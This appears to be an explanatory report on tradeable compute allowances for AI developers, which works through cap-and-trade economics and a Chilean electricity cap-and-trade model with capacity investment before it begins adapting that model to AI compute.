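# Tradeable compute allowances for AI developers: lessons from a cap-and-trade model with capacity investment

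## Emission allowances, AI compute and the proposals that connect them

A tradeable compute allowance lets its holder use a stated amount of computation for artificial intelligence (AI) or sell that right. A regulator would fix the total number of allowances for a period and penalise any developer that used more computation than its allowances covered. The idea comes from cap-and-trade, a form of environmental regulation that governments apply mostly to greenhouse gases and air pollution. The European Union has run the best-known scheme since 2005, and California, China and South Korea run others. Several authors proposed versions for AI in 2026, with different rules and purposes. As of early December 2026, no government has adopted one.

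### How cap-and-trade works

An emission allowance permits its holder to emit one tonne of a pollutant, and the cap is the total number of allowances that the regulator issues for a period. In a simple example, two power companies, North and South, each emit 100 tonnes a year. The regulator issues 120 allowances and gives each company 60, so together they must cut 80 tonnes. Each tonne costs more to cut than the last, because the companies make the easiest cuts first. North pays $1 to avoid its first tonne, $2 for its second, and so on. South's equipment is harder to modify, so it pays $3 for its first tonne, $6 for its second, and so on.

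If the companies cannot trade, each cuts 40 tonnes, which costs North $820 and South $2,460. But South's fortieth tonne costs $120 to avoid, while North could avoid a forty-first for $41, so both gain if North makes the extra cut and sells South the allowance it frees. They keep trading until the last tonne costs both companies the same amount, $60, which happens when North has cut 60 tonnes and South 20. The price of an allowance is then also $60. The total cost has fallen from $3,280 to $2,460, and emissions are still 120 tonnes. In symbols, if c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the last tonne each company cuts and p is the allowance price, trade stops where c₁ = c₂ = p.

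The cap therefore fixes the total, and trading determines which companies make the cuts. This argument assumes price-taking: each company acts as though its own trades do not move the price. That assumption is doubtful with only two companies, which matters for AI because only a few developers work at the frontier.

A cap of 120 binds, because the companies would emit more without it. A cap of 200 or more is slack, so nobody needs to cut anything and an allowance is worth nothing. Some caps in between bind but have little effect. With 190 allowances, the companies cut only ten tonnes and the price drops to about $8. The term "weak cap" covers both slack caps and caps that bind at a price too low to shift investment much. Europe began with a weak cap. Christoph recalls in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that regulators issued too many allowances in the early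 years, prices crashed and critics declared the scheme dead. Regulators then tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have since fallen by roughly 47%, though recession and subsidies for wind and solar power account for part of that.

The regulator can also sell the allowances in a first auction. Each company will bid up to what it would cost to make the cut that an allowance lets it avoid, so a single-price auction of the same 120 allowances also settles at $60. North and South make the same cuts as before, but now the government collects $7,200. Companies can re-trade allowances after the auction or hand-out. South may run short in a cold winter or have some to spare in a mild one, and the price moves as companies adjust.

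Most schemes also allow banking, which means saving unused allowances for a later period. If North expects a price of $90 next year, it can profit by cutting a sixty-first tonne today for $61 and keeping the allowance. Banking brings cuts forward and ties today's price to the price companies expect later.

### Why investment matters

So far the companies have only adjusted what they already own. In electricity generation, the larger emission cuts come from replacing power stations, which run for decades. Suppose a cleaner design costs $4,000 more to build, lasts 20 years and avoids 10 tonnes of emissions a year. Ignoring interest, that is $20 per tonne avoided, so the company should build it if it expects allowances to cost more than $20 on average over those 20 years.

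The company's choice of plant depends on the average allowance price it expects, not just today's price. If allowances cost $60 now but the company expects the government to relent after two years and let the price fall to $10, the average is $15 and it builds the dirtier plant. If allowances cost $5 now but the company expects the price to rise to $40 after five years, the average is about $31 and it builds the cleaner one. The choice is also hard to undo, because once the dirtier plant is built, its construction cost is already spent and the owner will run it as long as its revenue covers fuel and allowances. A few years of a weak cap can therefore lead to equipment that emits for much longer. This concern is relevant to a two-stage model of Chile's electricity sector, in which a weak cap changed the technology mix (the shares of output from coal, solar and other methods) too little to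 meet the country's pledges.

### Compute as capacity and as use

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run AI models. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps on a chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) counts compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to restrict. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that a supplier can refuse to sell. A few companies dominate the key steps of their manufacture, and large clusters of them draw enough power to be conspicuous. Sastry and colleagues add that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. A market in allowances would depend most on this property.

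AI chips are capacity, as power stations are. A chip's capacity is its rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and its use is the number of FLOP it performs over a year. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in a large training run, performs a little over 10²² FLOP if it runs continuously for a year. A job of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy about 80,000 such chips for a year. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) gives a price of around $30,000 for an H100, so the chips alone would cost about $2.4 billion. Like the power company, a developer that commits such a sum has to guess what allowances will cost over the life of the hardware.

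Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, as it processes vast amounts of data. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. One answer takes far less compute than a training run, but the total across all queries is large. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a model with half a trillion parameters needs about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an average query, and that OpenAI was handling around 2.5 billion queries a day in 2025. That comes to somewhat under 10²⁷ FLOP a year, close to their figure for the largest training runs. A cap on only training or only inference would therefore leave a very large amount of compute uncovered.

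A power plant's emission factor is the tonnes it emits per unit of electricity. The counterpart for AI is compute intensity, the compute used per unit of output. Emissions are a by-product that a solar farm almost entirely avoids, whereas compute is an input that a developer can reduce per answer but not eliminate. A FLOP also does not harm anyone in the way that a tonne of pollutant does. Christoph, who favours compute allowances, concedes that "compute is not harm" and regards allowances as one layer of regulation among several.

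### Three proposals and their aims

Bornstein and Bedi want AI to become more efficient, to reduce its emissions and to help academics and smaller companies compete with the largest developers. They propose a yearly cap on the power that companies use for inference, with free allowances that an efficient company can sell or bank. They leave training out because they think a cap on all FLOP would damage research. They also prove in a simple model that a developer facing an allowance price uses less compute.

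Christoph, writing for the World Economic Forum, focuses on safety. A regulator would define which training runs are high-stakes, cap the compute available for them and require developers to hold allowances. A risk weight would lower the requirement for developers whose safeguards satisfy independent evaluators, so spending on safety would save a developer money.

The most ambitious scheme is part of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four co-authors released in July 2026. They call it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), the participating countries cap the production of compute and robots,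 auction the allowances to build them, let companies trade the allowances freely and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend.

Here the cap serves to slow growth, although most governments want more of it. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains why in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If advanced AI let the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to the Chinese in ten years, and the fear of that could set off another arms race. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, adds that the cap would also leave a country with fewer robots, so it could not rebuild its chip factories as quickly if the agreement collapsed.

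These aims conflict more than their shared vocabulary suggests. Suppose a developer finds an algorithm that does the same work with half the FLOP. Encouraging such discoveries is the purpose of Bornstein and Bedi's proposal. Under Plan A, the discovery would weaken the cap, because each chip the auction allowed could now do twice the work. Plan A has a second safeguard, a ceiling on how capable AI systems may become, which the two governments raise together. Without it, a limit on chips would slow AI less with each improvement in software.

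The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to hold back Chinese AI, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek responded with methods that needed much less compute for comparable results. The officials who designed the controls saw this as a way around them. Bornstein and Bedi cite the episode as evidence that scarcity leads to efficiency. They are probably right, but one company's response to export restrictions is weak evidence of how much a modest allowance price would improve efficiency.

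The table sets out how four responses by developers would count under each proposal.

| Developer's response | Bornstein and Bedi: efficiency and access | Christoph: safer training | Plan A: slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the same queries with half the compute | Success | Little bearing, since the cap covers training | Failure, if the freed chips go to new work |
| Trains a stronger model with the same compute | Outside the cap | Failure, unless evaluators raise the risk weight | Failure, unless the capability ceiling stops it |
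| Spends more on evaluations and security | Little bearing | Success | Useful, but no effect on the cap |
| Moves work to data centres outside the scheme | Failure | Failure | Failure |

Only the last row has the same verdict throughout. Leakage is economists' term for the movement of a capped activity to places, firms or equipment that the cap does not cover.

Plan A's auction revenue adds a further complication. Growiec and colleagues treat the auction as roughly a tax on compute and robots combined with a basic income, so a higher allowance price helps by funding larger payments. But a developer that learns to manage with fewer chips bids less for the right to build them, which reduces those payments.

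### The state of policy in late 2026

Markets in compute itself exist. Companies such as CoreWeave and SF Compute rent out AI chips on demand, and Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market* describes an attempt by the trading firm OneChronos to run auctions for graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip. These markets trade the use of chips without capping the total, so when prices rise, suppliers have a reason to install more.

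A market in allowances needs a government to limit their supply. Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory Trading*, finds that such trading is common in environmental and natural-resource regulation but rare elsewhere, apart from isolated cases such as taxi licences, liquor licences and airport landing slots. Legislators have adopted few, if any, of the proposals to extend it to other fields.

The American debate of autumn 2026 has mostly been about policies other than tradeable allowances. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres, and Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) argues for a broader "Limits to AI Act". Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* on 3 December that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors.

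Members of the AI Futures Project have proposed simpler measures that a single country could adopt. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested that each company devote at least 70% of its compute, say, to serving customers and 25% to safety work that it publishes. In November, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a 15% ceiling on the share that goes to making models more capable, with independent auditors verifying each company's figures. They estimate that such a ceiling, starting in January 2027, would delay runaway AI progress by about a year, which they would use to prepare a more durable measure, such as Plan A. Under a ceiling on shares, unlike a cap, a company that doubles its stock of chips also doubles the compute it may spend on research.

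## The Chilean electricity model and its finding about weak caps

Since 2017 Chile has taxed the carbon dioxide that large power plants emit, at $5 a tonne. The rate is low, and Diaz, Muñoz and Moreno (2020), in *Equilibrium Analysis of a Tax on Carbon Emissions with Pass-through Restrictions*, explain how the rules weaken the tax further. Chile's system operator must ignore the tax when it compares plants' running costs to decide which ones run, so a coal plant runs as often as it did before the tax. When the electricity price does not cover a plant's tax bill, every plant running at that hour, including solar and wind farms, pays a share of the shortfall. Diaz and colleagues estimate that a $30 tax under these rules would cut emissions by 7% in a simplified version of Chile's electricity sector in 2050, compared with 64% for an ordinary $30 tax.

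Amigo, Cea-Echenique and Feijoo (2020), in *An Emissions Trading System to reach NDC targets*, studied cap-and-trade as an alternative. They asked whether a cap based on Chile's Paris Agreement pledge would lead generators to replace coal and gas with cleaner plants. They concluded that this cap would do too little and that Chile needed one about half as large. The study was published in *Energy* as *A two stage cap-and-trade model with allowance re-trading and capacity investment* (2021). The equations and figures below come from the 2020 preprint.

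### The order of decisions

The model runs from 2019 to 2050. It has ten producers, one for each technology: coal, gas, diesel, biomass, geothermal, solar, wind and three kinds of hydropower. In the model, a single producer therefore owns every coal plant in the country.

In the first stage, producers do not yet know how fast demand for electricity will grow. Each one generates with the plant it already has, orders new capacity and buys allowances at an auction. Everyone then learns which of several demand scenarios has come true. In the second stage, producers generate electricity in every remaining year, build more capacity if that is profitable, and re-trade allowances once for the whole period.

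An allowance covers one tonne emitted in any year up to 2050. Producers have to match their emissions with allowances only over the whole period, so they can bank allowances for decades or use most of them early.

### What the producers and the auctioneer choose

A producer's running cost minus its revenue, for an output q sold at a price p, is

f(p, q) = aq + (b/2)q² − pq

Here a is the cost of the first unit of output, and b makes each further unit cost a little more than the last. The producer chooses its output Q, its new capacity x, the allowances A that it buys at auction, and the allowances P and V that it later buys and sells in re-trading. It makes these choices to minimise

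f(πᵈ(0), Q(0)) + πᵃA + I·x(0) + Σω Pr(ω) · [ Σₜ (1 + R)⁻ᵗ · { TC(t)·f(πᵈ(t,ω), Q(t,ω)) + TCR(t)·I·x(t,ω) } + πᵛ(ω)·(P(ω) − V(ω)) ]

The three prices are πᵈ for electricity, πᵃ for an allowance at auction and πᵛ for an allowance in re-trading. The terms before the first sum are the producer's first-stage operating result, auction bill and construction bill, where I is the construction cost per megawatt (MW). The rest is the expected cost of the second stage. Pr(ω) is the probability of demand scenario ω, and R is the interest rate used to discount later years. TC and TCR adjust running and construction costs as technology changes, for example as solar and wind become cheaper.

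Four limits restrict these choices.

| Limit | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Q(t,ω) ≤ CF·τ·[K + x(0) + later x that is ready by year t] | Output cannot exceed what existing plant K and completed new plant can produce in τ hours at capacity factor CF |
| Natural resources | K + x(0) + Σₜ x(t,ω) ≤ RP | Total capacity cannot exceed the country's potential for that technology |
| Resale | V(ω) ≤ A | A producer cannot sell more allowances than it bought at auction |
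| Compliance | ε·[Q(0) + Σₜ Q(t,ω)] ≤ A + P(ω) − V(ω) | Emissions over the whole period cannot exceed the allowances the producer holds after re-trading |

The emission factor, ε, is measured in tonnes per megawatt-hour (MWh). It is zero for solar and wind, but their producers may still buy allowances at auction and resell them.

The auctioneer chooses how many allowances θ to sell. It maximises its revenue πᵃθ minus F(θ), a term that can stand for the harm from emissions. The model also lets the auctioneer be unsure how large the country's carbon budget is. If the budget has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, the auctioneer must keep the chance of overselling below some small probability, which limits it to

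θ ≤ μ + σ·Φ⁻¹(probability)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. With a mean of 930 million tonnes (Mt), a standard deviation of 50 Mt and a tolerated chance of 5%, the auctioneer could sell about 848 million allowances. Amigo and colleagues set σ to zero in their runs with known demand, so there the limit is simply the cap. They mention an official Chilean estimate of $32 for the harm from a tonne, but they do not seem to have charged it to the auctioneer. An auctioneer that counted $32 of harm per tonne would refuse to sell at $24, which is the price at their loosest cap.

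Prices adjust until four markets clear. Producers together buy exactly the θ allowances on offer, and in every scenario, purchases in re-trading equal sales. Electricity output equals demand in the opening period and in each later year of every scenario. The equilibrium is a set of prices and choices at which these markets clear and no producer could lower its cost by choosing differently. Finding it means solving a "mixed complementarity problem", in which every condition takes an either-or form. For example, either the last megawatt of solar breaks even or nobody builds solar.

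### How an allowance price leads to investment

A producer adds capacity until the earnings of the last megawatt only just cover its cost. Let α(t,ω) be the scarcity value of output, meaning the margin between the electricity price and a plant's own running and allowance costs when the plant is at full output, after discounting and weighting by probability. If natural resources are not a constraint, then any technology that producers build in the first stage satisfies

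I = CF·τ·Σ α(t,ω)

where the sum covers all later years and scenarios. If the right-hand side is smaller than I, nobody builds.

The preprint's appendix prints this condition, numbered A.12, without the factor CF·τ, which converts megawatts into megawatt-hours. For a solar farm that averages a quarter of its maximum output, the factor is about 2,190 a year. The omission is probably a typing error, because the factor follows from the paper's Lagrangian (the expression from which all its conditions are derived) and appears in the matching condition for later investments. In the objective as printed, TC multiplies revenue as well as running cost, so a technology whose costs fell would also earn less per megawatt-hour. If the computer code did the same, it would understate the returns to solar and wind.

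Allowances enter through running costs. Leaving aside discounting and technical change, a plant with spare capacity produces up to the point where

πᵈ = a + bQ + ε·πᵛ

so each megawatt-hour costs the emission factor times the allowance price on top of fuel and other running costs. A producer that already holds enough allowances faces the same cost, because it could have sold the ones it uses. Diaz and colleagues put running costs at $34 per MWh for coal and $88 for gas, with emission factors of 0.95 and 0.44. An allowance price of $24 raises those costs to about $57 and $99. With these figures, coal stays cheaper to run than gas until allowances cost more than $106.

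A new solar plant can undercut coal much sooner. Diaz and colleagues assume that a solar farm costs $1,200 per kilowatt. If it lasts 25 years, averages a quarter of its maximum output and has to earn 7% a year on the investment, it needs about $47 per MWh. The farm loses money if coal sets the electricity price at its running cost of $34. Once the allowance price passes about $14, coal costs more than $47 to run and the farm becomes profitable.

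In the Chilean model, the switch is more gradual than this. The b term makes each additional unit of solar output cost more than the last, so each new block of solar needs a higher electricity price. Existing coal plants also have an advantage because they compete on running cost alone.

The auction price depends on what producers expect in re-trading. If allowances cost less at auction than producers expected to receive for them later, they would buy more and resell. If allowances cost more, producers would wait. So

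πᵃ = Σω Pr(ω)·πᵛ(ω)

and the auction price equals the expected re-trading price. The argument is simplest when the limit on resale does not bind. The equality survives when it does, because each extra allowance bought at auction raises the limit by one. When demand is certain there is only one scenario, the two prices coincide and re-trading serves no purpose, since everybody can buy the right number of allowances at the start.

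These prices are in the money of the opening period. The same allowance could cover a tonne in 2019 or in 2045, so its price in later money rises with interest. At 5% a year, $24 in 2019 becomes about $85 in 2045. This rising price is a considerably stronger incentive than a tax that stays at $24, and comparisons with Chile's $5 tax should allow for it.

### Turning the pledge into a cap

Chile had pledged to cut its greenhouse gas emissions per unit of economic output to at least 30% below the 2007 level by 2030. Such a target permits more emissions when the economy grows faster. *A post-COVID-19 economic assessment of the Chilean NDC revision*, which simulates Chile's whole economy, confirms that these targets become less strict under high growth. To obtain a fixed cap, Amigo and colleagues used a projection in which the pledge amounted to 131 Mt of emissions in 2030.

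The pledge was not demanding, since it left room for emissions to grow by about a quarter from their 2016 level. According to the preprint, the electricity sector emitted 36.25 Mt that year, or 35.1% of the total, which implies about 103 Mt for the whole economy.

Amigo and colleagues assigned 30% of Chile's permitted emissions to electricity and added up the years. This gave 398 Mt for 2019 to 2030 and, on a path towards Chile's later goal of carbon neutrality by 2050, another 533 Mt for the following two decades, or about 930 Mt in total. They call this an upper limit because electricity's share of emissions should fall as the sector becomes cleaner. However, the 30% share is hard to reconcile with the 35.1% they report for 2016, which would have given an even looser cap of about 1,090 Mt.

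### Results when demand is certain

In the first runs of the model, everyone knows future demand, and the caps range from 100 to 1,000 Mt. The 100 Mt cap is extreme because the sector would use it up in less than three years at the 2016 rate.

| Cap for 2019–2050 | Allowance price per tonne | Coal and gas in 2050 | Coal disappears | New capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45.5% (all thermal plant) | Not by 2050 | 17.4 GW |
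| 1,000 Mt | $24 | 30% | Not by 2050 | 25.6 GW |
| 700 Mt | $35 | 16% | Not by 2050 | Not reported |
| 500 Mt | $45 | 0% | 2041 | About 37 GW |
| 100 Mt | $174 | 0% | 2022 | About 40 GW |

For the loosest cap, the preprint gives $24 in its text but $23 in its summary table. The last two capacity figures follow from the additions it reports at 100 Mt, 24.67 gigawatts (GW) of solar and 14.94 GW of wind, and from its statement that total investment is 7% higher at 100 Mt than at 500 Mt.

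Chile had also pledged to phase out coal by 2040 and to produce 70% of its electricity from renewable sources by 2050. The renewable target was easier to meet because the government counts large hydropower towards it. Under the 1,000 Mt cap, coal and gas supply 30% of electricity in 2050, and nearly all of the other 70% is renewable. A country can thus meet its renewable target while still burning a good deal of coal. Phasing out coal requires a tighter cap. With a cap of 500 Mt, coal lasts until 2041, one year too long, and the authors find that a cap of 300 to 400 Mt, with allowances at $56 or more, would clearly remove it.

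### Whether a weak cap leaves the mix unchanged

In the Chilean model, even a weak cap changed the technology mix. Under the 1,000 Mt cap, which is looser than the pledge, allowances had a positive price, and new capacity rose from 17.38 to 25.58 GW. The extra 8.2 GW equals about a third of all the capacity Chile had at the time of the study. Nearly all the new capacity was solar and wind, and the fossil share in 2050 fell by about 15 percentage points. These results are less stark than the abstract's statement that the pledge "does not encourage a shift to greener technologies".

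Amigo and colleagues did not run a cap of exactly 930 Mt. Linear interpolation between their results for 1,000 and 700 Mt gives an allowance price of about $27 and a coal and gas share of about 27% in 2050. Their more careful wording, that the mix does not change substantially, is defensible if a substantial change means the end of coal, but it understates the cap's effect on investment.

A slack cap changes nothing, but even a weak cap can affect investment if it binds. Diaz and colleagues modelled a slack cap as a comparison for Chile's tax. In their simplified version of 2050, generators emit 117.12 Mt a year without any policy. When the cap is also 117.12 Mt, the allowance price is zero and generators build the same 14.84 GW of coal. Lowering the cap by 7% raises the price to only $3.79, but coal capacity falls by 1 GW and solar and wind capacity nearly doubles, from 3.5 to 6.55 GW.

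In the same model, a price of $30, whether from an ordinary tax or a much tighter cap, cuts coal capacity by more than half, to 6.38 GW. This looks inconsistent with the Chilean study, where coal survives at $24 and $35. One likely reason is that the model of Diaz and colleagues starts with no power plants, so a coal plant has to earn back $3,000 per kilowatt, while in the model of Amigo and colleagues the coal plants already exist. Costs and demand also differ, so the gap between the results does not precisely measure the effect of existing plants. It suggests, though, that a modest allowance price has the most influence before companies build.

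*Identifying Operation Equilibrium in Integrated Electricity, Natural Gas, and Carbon-Emission Markets* (2022), which presents a third model, also warns that a loose cap may give generators too weak a price signal. It adds that too strict a cap can interfere with normal operation and lead to power cuts. The Chilean model cannot show these disruptions because it requires producers to meet demand in full. In its 100 Mt run, coal disappears in 2022, three years after the start, in a country that was getting most of its electricity from coal and gas.

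### Why the price quadruples and investment hardly moves

When the cap tightens from 500 to 100 Mt, the allowance price rises from $45 to $174, but new capacity grows by only 7%. The paper doesn't explain this result, but the structure of the model accounts for most of it. Coal and gas are already gone by 2050 under the 500 Mt cap. Because demand is fixed, the country needs roughly the same stock of clean plant in 2050 under either cap, and the tighter cap mainly makes producers build it sooner. Solar, wind, biomass and small hydropower reach 60% of generation in 2038 under the 500 Mt cap and in 2025 under the 100 Mt cap. A solar farm that opens in 2025 rather than 2038 adds the same amount to total new capacity, but it displaces coal for 13 more years.

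Building early is expensive because the producer pays for the plant before costs have fallen, loses years of interest on the money, and leaves usable coal and gas plants idle. The allowance price reflects the cost of avoiding the last tonne of emissions, so it climbs steeply even though the final stock of plant barely changes. The tighter cap cut emissions by four-fifths, but this effect barely shows in total investment.

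### Results when demand is uncertain

In a second set of runs, Amigo and colleagues used five equally likely demand scenarios from a Chilean government roadmap. Three assume low, medium and high economic growth. "Electrification" assumes that heating, industry and transport switch from fuels to electricity. "High Effort" assumes strong energy-saving policies and has the lowest demand.

Producers now have to buy allowances before they know which scenario they will face. The auction price at the 1,000 Mt cap is $46, nearly twice the price when demand is certain, and at 100 Mt it exceeds $300. The auction price is an average of the re-trading prices across scenarios, which can differ widely. Re-trading prices of $0, $20, $40, $70 and $100, for instance, would also average $46. In the model's high-growth scenario, the re-trading price rises above $400.

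Some of the increase from $24 to $46, perhaps most of it, comes from fitting more electricity under the same cap rather than from uncertainty. All five scenarios have higher demand than the single projection, from a different government body, used in the first set of runs. Isolating the effect of uncertainty would have required comparing the five scenarios with a single known level of demand equal to their average.

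The table gives the new capacity that producers build from 2019 to 2050 in each scenario, in gigawatts.

| Scenario | No cap | 1,000 Mt cap | 100 Mt cap | Increase from 1,000 to 100 Mt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Effort | 22.93 | 41.08 | 49.79 | 21% |
| Low growth | 29.47 | 51.52 | 57.20 | 11% |
| Middling growth | 33.73 | 59.80 | 62.34 | 4% |
| Electrification | 41.96 | 66.79 | 70.65 | 6% |
| High growth | 43.13 | 72.72 | 73.96 | 2% |

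With high growth, the loosest cap leads to almost as much building as the tightest. The paper gives the difference as 3%, but 73.96 is only 1.7% more than 72.72. The 1,000 Mt cap is far from weak in this scenario, because rising demand would push emissions well past it if producers kept relying on coal, so they have to build clean plants. High growth is also the only scenario in which this cap removes coal, in 2049 or 2050. With slower growth, coal and gas still have a significant share at the end, because there are enough allowances to keep the plants running.

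Whether a cap is weak therefore depends as much on demand as on the number of allowances. If a regulator bases that number on past emissions, as Amigo and colleagues did, the cap could turn out to be strict or weak depending on how the economy grows.

The totals for new capacity are again similar, but the timing differs. Under high growth, coal and gas disappear soon after 2020 with the 100 Mt cap, while coal lasts nearly to 2050 with the 1,000 Mt cap. The earlier change raises the average electricity price for consumers in that scenario from $91 to $154 per MWh.

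### A special limit for coal

The paper also tests a coal-only rule that tied coal's use of allowances to a proportion of those it had bought at auction. With the proportion at 70%, coal disappeared by 2035. The paper suggests such a rule as a supplement to a tighter cap, which it still considers necessary for Chile.

The paper's description of the rule is ambiguous. The text defines the proportion as a limit on coal's permitted emissions, while the graph's caption calls it the proportion of allowances that coal sells in the second stage. The caption better fits the paper's explanation that coal needs more allowances to keep operating as the proportion rises. On that reading, coal has to resell 70% of the allowances it buys. It gets its money back for those, but even if it bought every allowance at the auction, it could keep only 30% of the cap.

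The allowance price falls once the proportion exceeds 30%. The paper connects this with the point at which coal buys all the allowances and other technologies can get them more cheaply in re-trading, but leaves a fuller analysis to later work.

The rule loses some of the benefit of trading, because a coal plant may have to make an expensive cut while a gas plant does not make a cheaper one. A government might accept the extra cost if it wanted to phase out coal for other reasons, such as air pollution.

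### Assumptions that affect the results

Every producer in the model is a price-taker. Diaz and colleagues report that three firms own 56% of Chile's generating capacity, although more than 200 new firms built plants in the five years before their study. A firm as large as those three could hold back allowances to raise the price for its rivals, or buy fewer to keep the price down, but the model excludes both possibilities.

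In the model, demand does not respond to price, so households and factories use the same amount of electricity at $154 per MWh as at $91. In practice they would use less at the higher price, which would free some allowances and lower their price. The model therefore probably overstates the price of allowances under tight caps.

The model has one producer per technology, so all coal plants share one cost curve and one owner. It therefore cannot show an old, inefficient coal plant selling its allowances to a newer one, although such trades are ordinary in real schemes. It also cannot represent a company that owns both coal and solar plants and offsets its losses on one with gains on the other. According to the paper, the same equations would work with individual firms if the data were available.

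Two further simplifications affect coal in opposite ways. The capacity limit never removes old plants, so a coal plant standing in 2019 is still available in 2050 without major repairs, which helps coal survive. But the model counts electricity by year rather than by hour, so a megawatt-hour of solar power at noon counts the same as a megawatt-hour supplied at midnight. This makes coal look easier to replace than it is. The ten technologies do not include batteries.

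Since 2020, solar and wind have grown faster in Chile than the model projected without a cap. The model had them supplying less than 40% of electricity in 2050, but they supplied over 38% in 2025 (Climate Action Tracker, *Chile's power shift*, 2026) and 40% in the first half of 2026 (Vera, *Generación eléctrica crece 5% el primer semestre*, 2026). Fossil fuels had fallen to 34% by 2025 (Ember, *Chile*, 2026), while the model still had thermal plants at 45.5% in 2050. Chile made this shift with a carbon tax, coal plant closures and much cheaper solar power, without the study's cap-and-trade scheme.

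So the projection without a cap was too pessimistic. If generators would emit less than the model assumed, any given number of allowances is worth less. A cap of 1,000 Mt that produced an allowance price of $24 in the model might not have constrained emissions in reality. The specific prices therefore deserve little confidence, but the warning about weak caps becomes stronger.

The model was more accurate about coal's persistence. Coal was still the largest single source of Chilean electricity in July 2026, at 23.3% (González Fritis, 2026, *Sistema eléctrico*). But July is a winter month, when solar output is low, and an annual model would not capture this seasonal difference.

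The most important assumption is probably that everyone believes the cap will hold until 2050. A producer builds a solar farm in 2019 partly because it knows how scarce allowances will be in the 2040s, and it would build less if it expected a later government to issue more of them.

Since the study, Chile's emissions target for 2030 has fallen from 131 Mt to 95 Mt, according to Climate Action Tracker. Under the study's method, the new target would give a cap of roughly 800 Mt for electricity, which is tighter than 930 Mt but still too loose to remove coal in the model. Chile has closed 11 coal plants since 2019, and its government restated the goal of ending coal power by 2040. In June 2026, however, with the closure plan under review, the minister Ximena Rincón acknowledged that two of the remaining plants, Nueva Ventanas and Campiche, had no closing date, according to El Mostrador's *Ministra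 Rincón y cese de centrales a carbón en Puchuncaví* (2026).

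## Rebuilding the model for AI developers

In the Chilean model, the allowance price determines how much clean capacity producers build. Bornstein and Bedi derive a simpler result for AI, in which one developer takes the allowance price as given and decides how much compute to use. Their result explains why a price reduces compute use, but it leaves out investment and how the price is set.

### One developer and a given price

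The developer chooses how many FLOP, x, to spend on inference in a year. More compute improves its models, with diminishing returns, so Bornstein and Bedi write the remaining error as 1/xᵏ. A larger k means that the developer needs fewer FLOP to reach a given error. Each FLOP costs a constant amount a for electricity, cooling and other infrastructure. The developer maximises

u(x) = −x⁻ᵏ − ax

and stops when the last FLOP improves performance by exactly what it costs. This gives their Theorem 1:

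x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Theorem 2 adds allowances. The developer receives enough of them for F FLOP and can sell y of them at a price b, where a negative y is a purchase. Its own use and its sales together cannot exceed F. Each FLOP now costs a + b, because the developer must either buy an allowance for it or give up the chance to sell one. So

x* = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)) and y* = F − x*

With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, the allowance price doubles the cost of compute, and the developer's use falls by 29%, from 10 to 7.07. With k = 3, the same doubling would cut use by only 16%. The free allocation F determines only whether the developer buys or sells allowances, not how much compute it uses.

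The proof assumes that b is positive, which ensures that the developer uses or sells every allowance. If the cap is slack, b is zero and the second formula reduces to the first, so the cap doesn't change the developer's behaviour. *Modelling and Calibration of Climate-Related Credit Risk Under the Emissions Trading System* (2026) has a similar result for carbon, in which behaviour returns to its no-policy level once the carbon price falls to zero.

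Bornstein and Bedi choose b themselves, but a simple extension links it to the cap. If all developers are identical and each receives F allowances, nobody has a reason to trade, so each uses exactly F and the price is

b = k/F^(k+1) − a

or zero if that is negative. With k = 1 and a = 0.01, an allocation of 7.07 gives a price of 0.01, an allocation of 9 gives about 0.002, and an allocation of 10 or more gives zero.

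The extension also qualifies their finding that allowances can leave a developer better off. At b = 0.01, a developer gains if it receives more than about 8.3 allowances, because it uses 7.07 and sells the rest. But identical developers cannot all sell, so the price would fall well below 0.01 if each received 8.3. The price would hold if each received 7.07, but all of them would be slightly worse off than without the scheme.

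A larger gap is that the developer cannot become more efficient. When it cuts its use from 10 to 7.07, its error rises from 0.100 to 0.141, so it saves compute by accepting a worse model. Bornstein and Bedi's allowances cover power, so a developer with a lower wattage per FLOP can do more with each one, but they treat that wattage as given. Their proposal is meant to reward investment in efficiency, but the theorem doesn't include such investment. The Chilean model includes it by letting producers build a cleaner technology.

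### Translating the electricity model

The mapping in the table below and the numerical example after it are original to this report. The closest published model is Zoettl's, in which companies invest in two technologies with different emission intensities and the allowance price depends on their choices.

| Chilean model | AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant | Chips and the method that runs on them | A developer can change the method and keep the chips |
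| Coal plant | Compute-heavy method on installed chips | Chips last for years, coal plants for decades |
| Solar or wind farm | Compute-light method | It uses less compute, but never none |
| Electricity | AI output, such as answers of a given quality | Answers from different models are not interchangeable |
| Emission factor | Compute intensity | It can fall quickly as methods improve |
| Construction cost | Cost of developing and installing the light method | Rivals can copy a method |
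| Carbon budget | Compute cap | No climate target or similar quantity determines its size |
| Auction and re-trading | Auction and re-trading | There are far fewer traders |

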